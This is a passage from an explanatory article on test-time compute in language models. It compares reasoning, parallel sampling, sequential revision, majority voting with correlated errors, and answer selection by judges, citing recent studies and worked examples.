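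Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen models to answer each question immediately and then to answer it again after full reasoning. They report how often an initially wrong answer came back unchanged:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 26.2% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench (hidden clues in a text) | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| MuSR (puzzles told as stories) | 61.9% | 58.7% |

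The larger model was no less likely to keep its first answer. The MuSR figures are high partly because some of its questions have only two options, so a second wrong answer has to be the same as the first, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. On the other two tests, reasoning replaced most of the wrong first answers, though the new answers may also have been wrong. This suggests that reasoning does more than justify the first answer.

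For the lamp question, this suggests that a model whose first idea is a blown bulb has a reasonable chance of dropping that idea, but it may also write at length about how to change the bulb.

### One long attempt or several?

A model can instead make several attempts, each without seeing the others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating this as interchangeable with using the same amount of computation on one longer attempt, because the two approaches fail in different ways.

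A single line of reasoning is better suited to depth. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, a majority vote among many short answers helped a Gemma 3 model only slightly, far less than written reasoning did. Each step in such a task depends on the one before, so many short attempts can't replace the intermediate work.

On competition maths, several separate attempts often do better than one long one. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal et al., 2025) compared prompting a model to keep thinking against using the same budget for several attempts and a vote. Voting was up to 20% more accurate. Repeated prompts to continue raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. The paper covers only mid-sized models.

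Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, investigated why. They compared independent attempts with a chain in which the model sees its earlier solutions and tries again. Independent attempts won on both competition maths and programming, with models from 2025. The researchers then tested three explanations:

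- Voting could account for the advantage. But when they let the chain choose among its solutions in the same way, independent attempts still won.
- The chain's longer prompts could be distracting. But adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to a prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems almost unchanged, at 63.2% compared with 62.2%.
- Seeing an earlier solution could discourage the model from exploring others. The evidence fits this best. Solutions within a chain resembled each other more than independent ones did, and the models wrote less reasoning when they could see earlier attempts.

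In one reasoning chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer to a problem, then repeated almost the same solution for its eighth. The correct answer was 735.

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, call such a rut an attractor, a set of answers that a method rarely leaves once it gets there. They tested 27 combinations of revision method, model and benchmark, covering maths and games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. At least 7.7% of the attractors contained only wrong answers to problems that the same model had solved in another run.

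Switching repeatedly between two models made runs less likely to get stuck. It also raised the share of problems for which a correct answer was found by 3.3 percentage points over independent sampling with the same amount of computation. This matters for low-prior answers because a second model might readily generate one that the first almost never produces.

Feedback can also make revision worthwhile. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared up to 256 independent calls to GPT-4o with up to 32 rounds of revision. Independent calls worked better on competition maths, but revision worked better on easier versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. Neither method helped much on the harder versions.

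However, the critic in the revision rounds had access to the correct answer. It didn't reveal the answer, but the model got another try only when it was wrong, so each new try signaled an error. Someone asking about a lamp can't give that feedback until they have tried a new bulb. The study also included no commonsense tasks.

### Many votes for the same wrong answer

Several attempts help only if they differ and something can pick out a good one. Majority voting is the simplest way to choose, and it works when the right answer is the most common. Suppose a question has two options and a model makes 11 independent attempts:

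| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority is right | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 8% | 98% |
| 5% | Almost never | 43% |

GPT-5 correctly answered "drive" in seven of its ten runs on the car-wash question, so taking the majority answer over many runs would probably help it. A model that is right three times in ten does much worse with a majority vote than with a single try, even though the right answer will almost certainly appear among its attempts.

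With more than two options, it also matters whether the wrong answers agree. Shen and Yao express this as a margin:

Δ = *p* − *κ*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt is right and *κ* is the share of wrong attempts that land on the most popular wrong answer. As votes are added, the chance that the winning answer is right moves toward 1 if Δ is positive and toward 0 if it is negative. With *p* at 0.3 and all wrong attempts giving the same answer, Δ is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. If the wrong attempts are spread evenly over seven answers, Δ is 0.3 − 0.1, or +0.2, and voting works even though most attempts are wrong.

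A strong salient cue should push *κ* towards 1, because it pulls every attempt towards the same answer. Shen and Yao found this kind of agreement on questions where a vote among 20 attempts had failed. On many of these questions, every wrong attempt gave the same answer, and agreement was higher in larger models and reasoning models. Part of the agreement follows from how they chose the questions, since a wrong answer has to be popular to win a vote, but it can win without every wrong attempt giving it.

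*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general limit for correlated votes. If *γ* measures the correlation between votes, then *n* votes are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*γ*. At a correlation of 0.25, even a million votes are worth no more than four independent ones.

Using different models should reduce the correlation between errors, but may not reduce it enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option.

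Shen and Yao got better results by consulting other models selectively. Their method compares a small Qwen model's answer partway through its reasoning with its final answer. If the two differ, three other models answer the question without seeing either. The answers differed on about 17% of questions, and the method raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. Some of the gain may come from consulting a bigger model rather than a different one, because one of the three has 70 billion parameters and the Qwen models have 4 and 8 billion.

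The trigger also works poorly on questions with a strong usual answer. If a model recommends walking to the car wash throughout its response, the response contains no contradiction, so the method wouldn't consult anyone.

### Recognising a good answer

If the right answer is in the minority, something other than a vote has to pick it. Microsoft's study assumed a perfect judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o was right 48.1% of the time on average, but at least one of its five attempts was right on 74.2% of questions. That is close to the 77.7% average of o3-mini, the best reasoning model on this test. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to verify answers might achieve much of the gain from a perfect judge.

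This is too optimistic for multiple-choice questions. GPQA has four options per question, so five random guesses would include the right answer 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 76%, of the time. If a perfect judge picked from those guesses, random guessing would score slightly higher than GPT-4o. The same problem affects the Colombian law questions, where at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. On four-option questions, 15 random guessers would do about as well. Having a right answer among the candidates means little unless the judge can recognise it without an answer key.

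When no program can check the answer, the model may have to judge its own attempts. The evidence on how well it does this is mixed. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B to choose between an earlier and a later answer from the same line of reasoning when the two disagreed. It chose the later one at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

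*HeavySkill* (2026) reports better results when a model reviews 16 separate attempts and then reasons again. This method beat majority voting and often recovered the right answer when fewer than half of the attempts contained it. It may have worked better because the reviewer could compare independent attempts, while Qwen3-8B chose between two stages of the same reasoning. The studies also used different models and questions, which could explain the difference instead.

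Everyday constraints may be fairly easy to recognise once an attempt mentions them, since models usually answered correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about such facts directly. If one attempt in 16 includes the fact that the street is dark, a reviewer might see that this decides the answer, even though the other 15 recommend a new bulb.

CORE-100 would be a good test of this. Researchers could sample 16 answers to both versions of every question, then compare a single answer, a majority vote and a review by the same model. Using both versions would show whether the reviewer simply prefers the most unusual answer.
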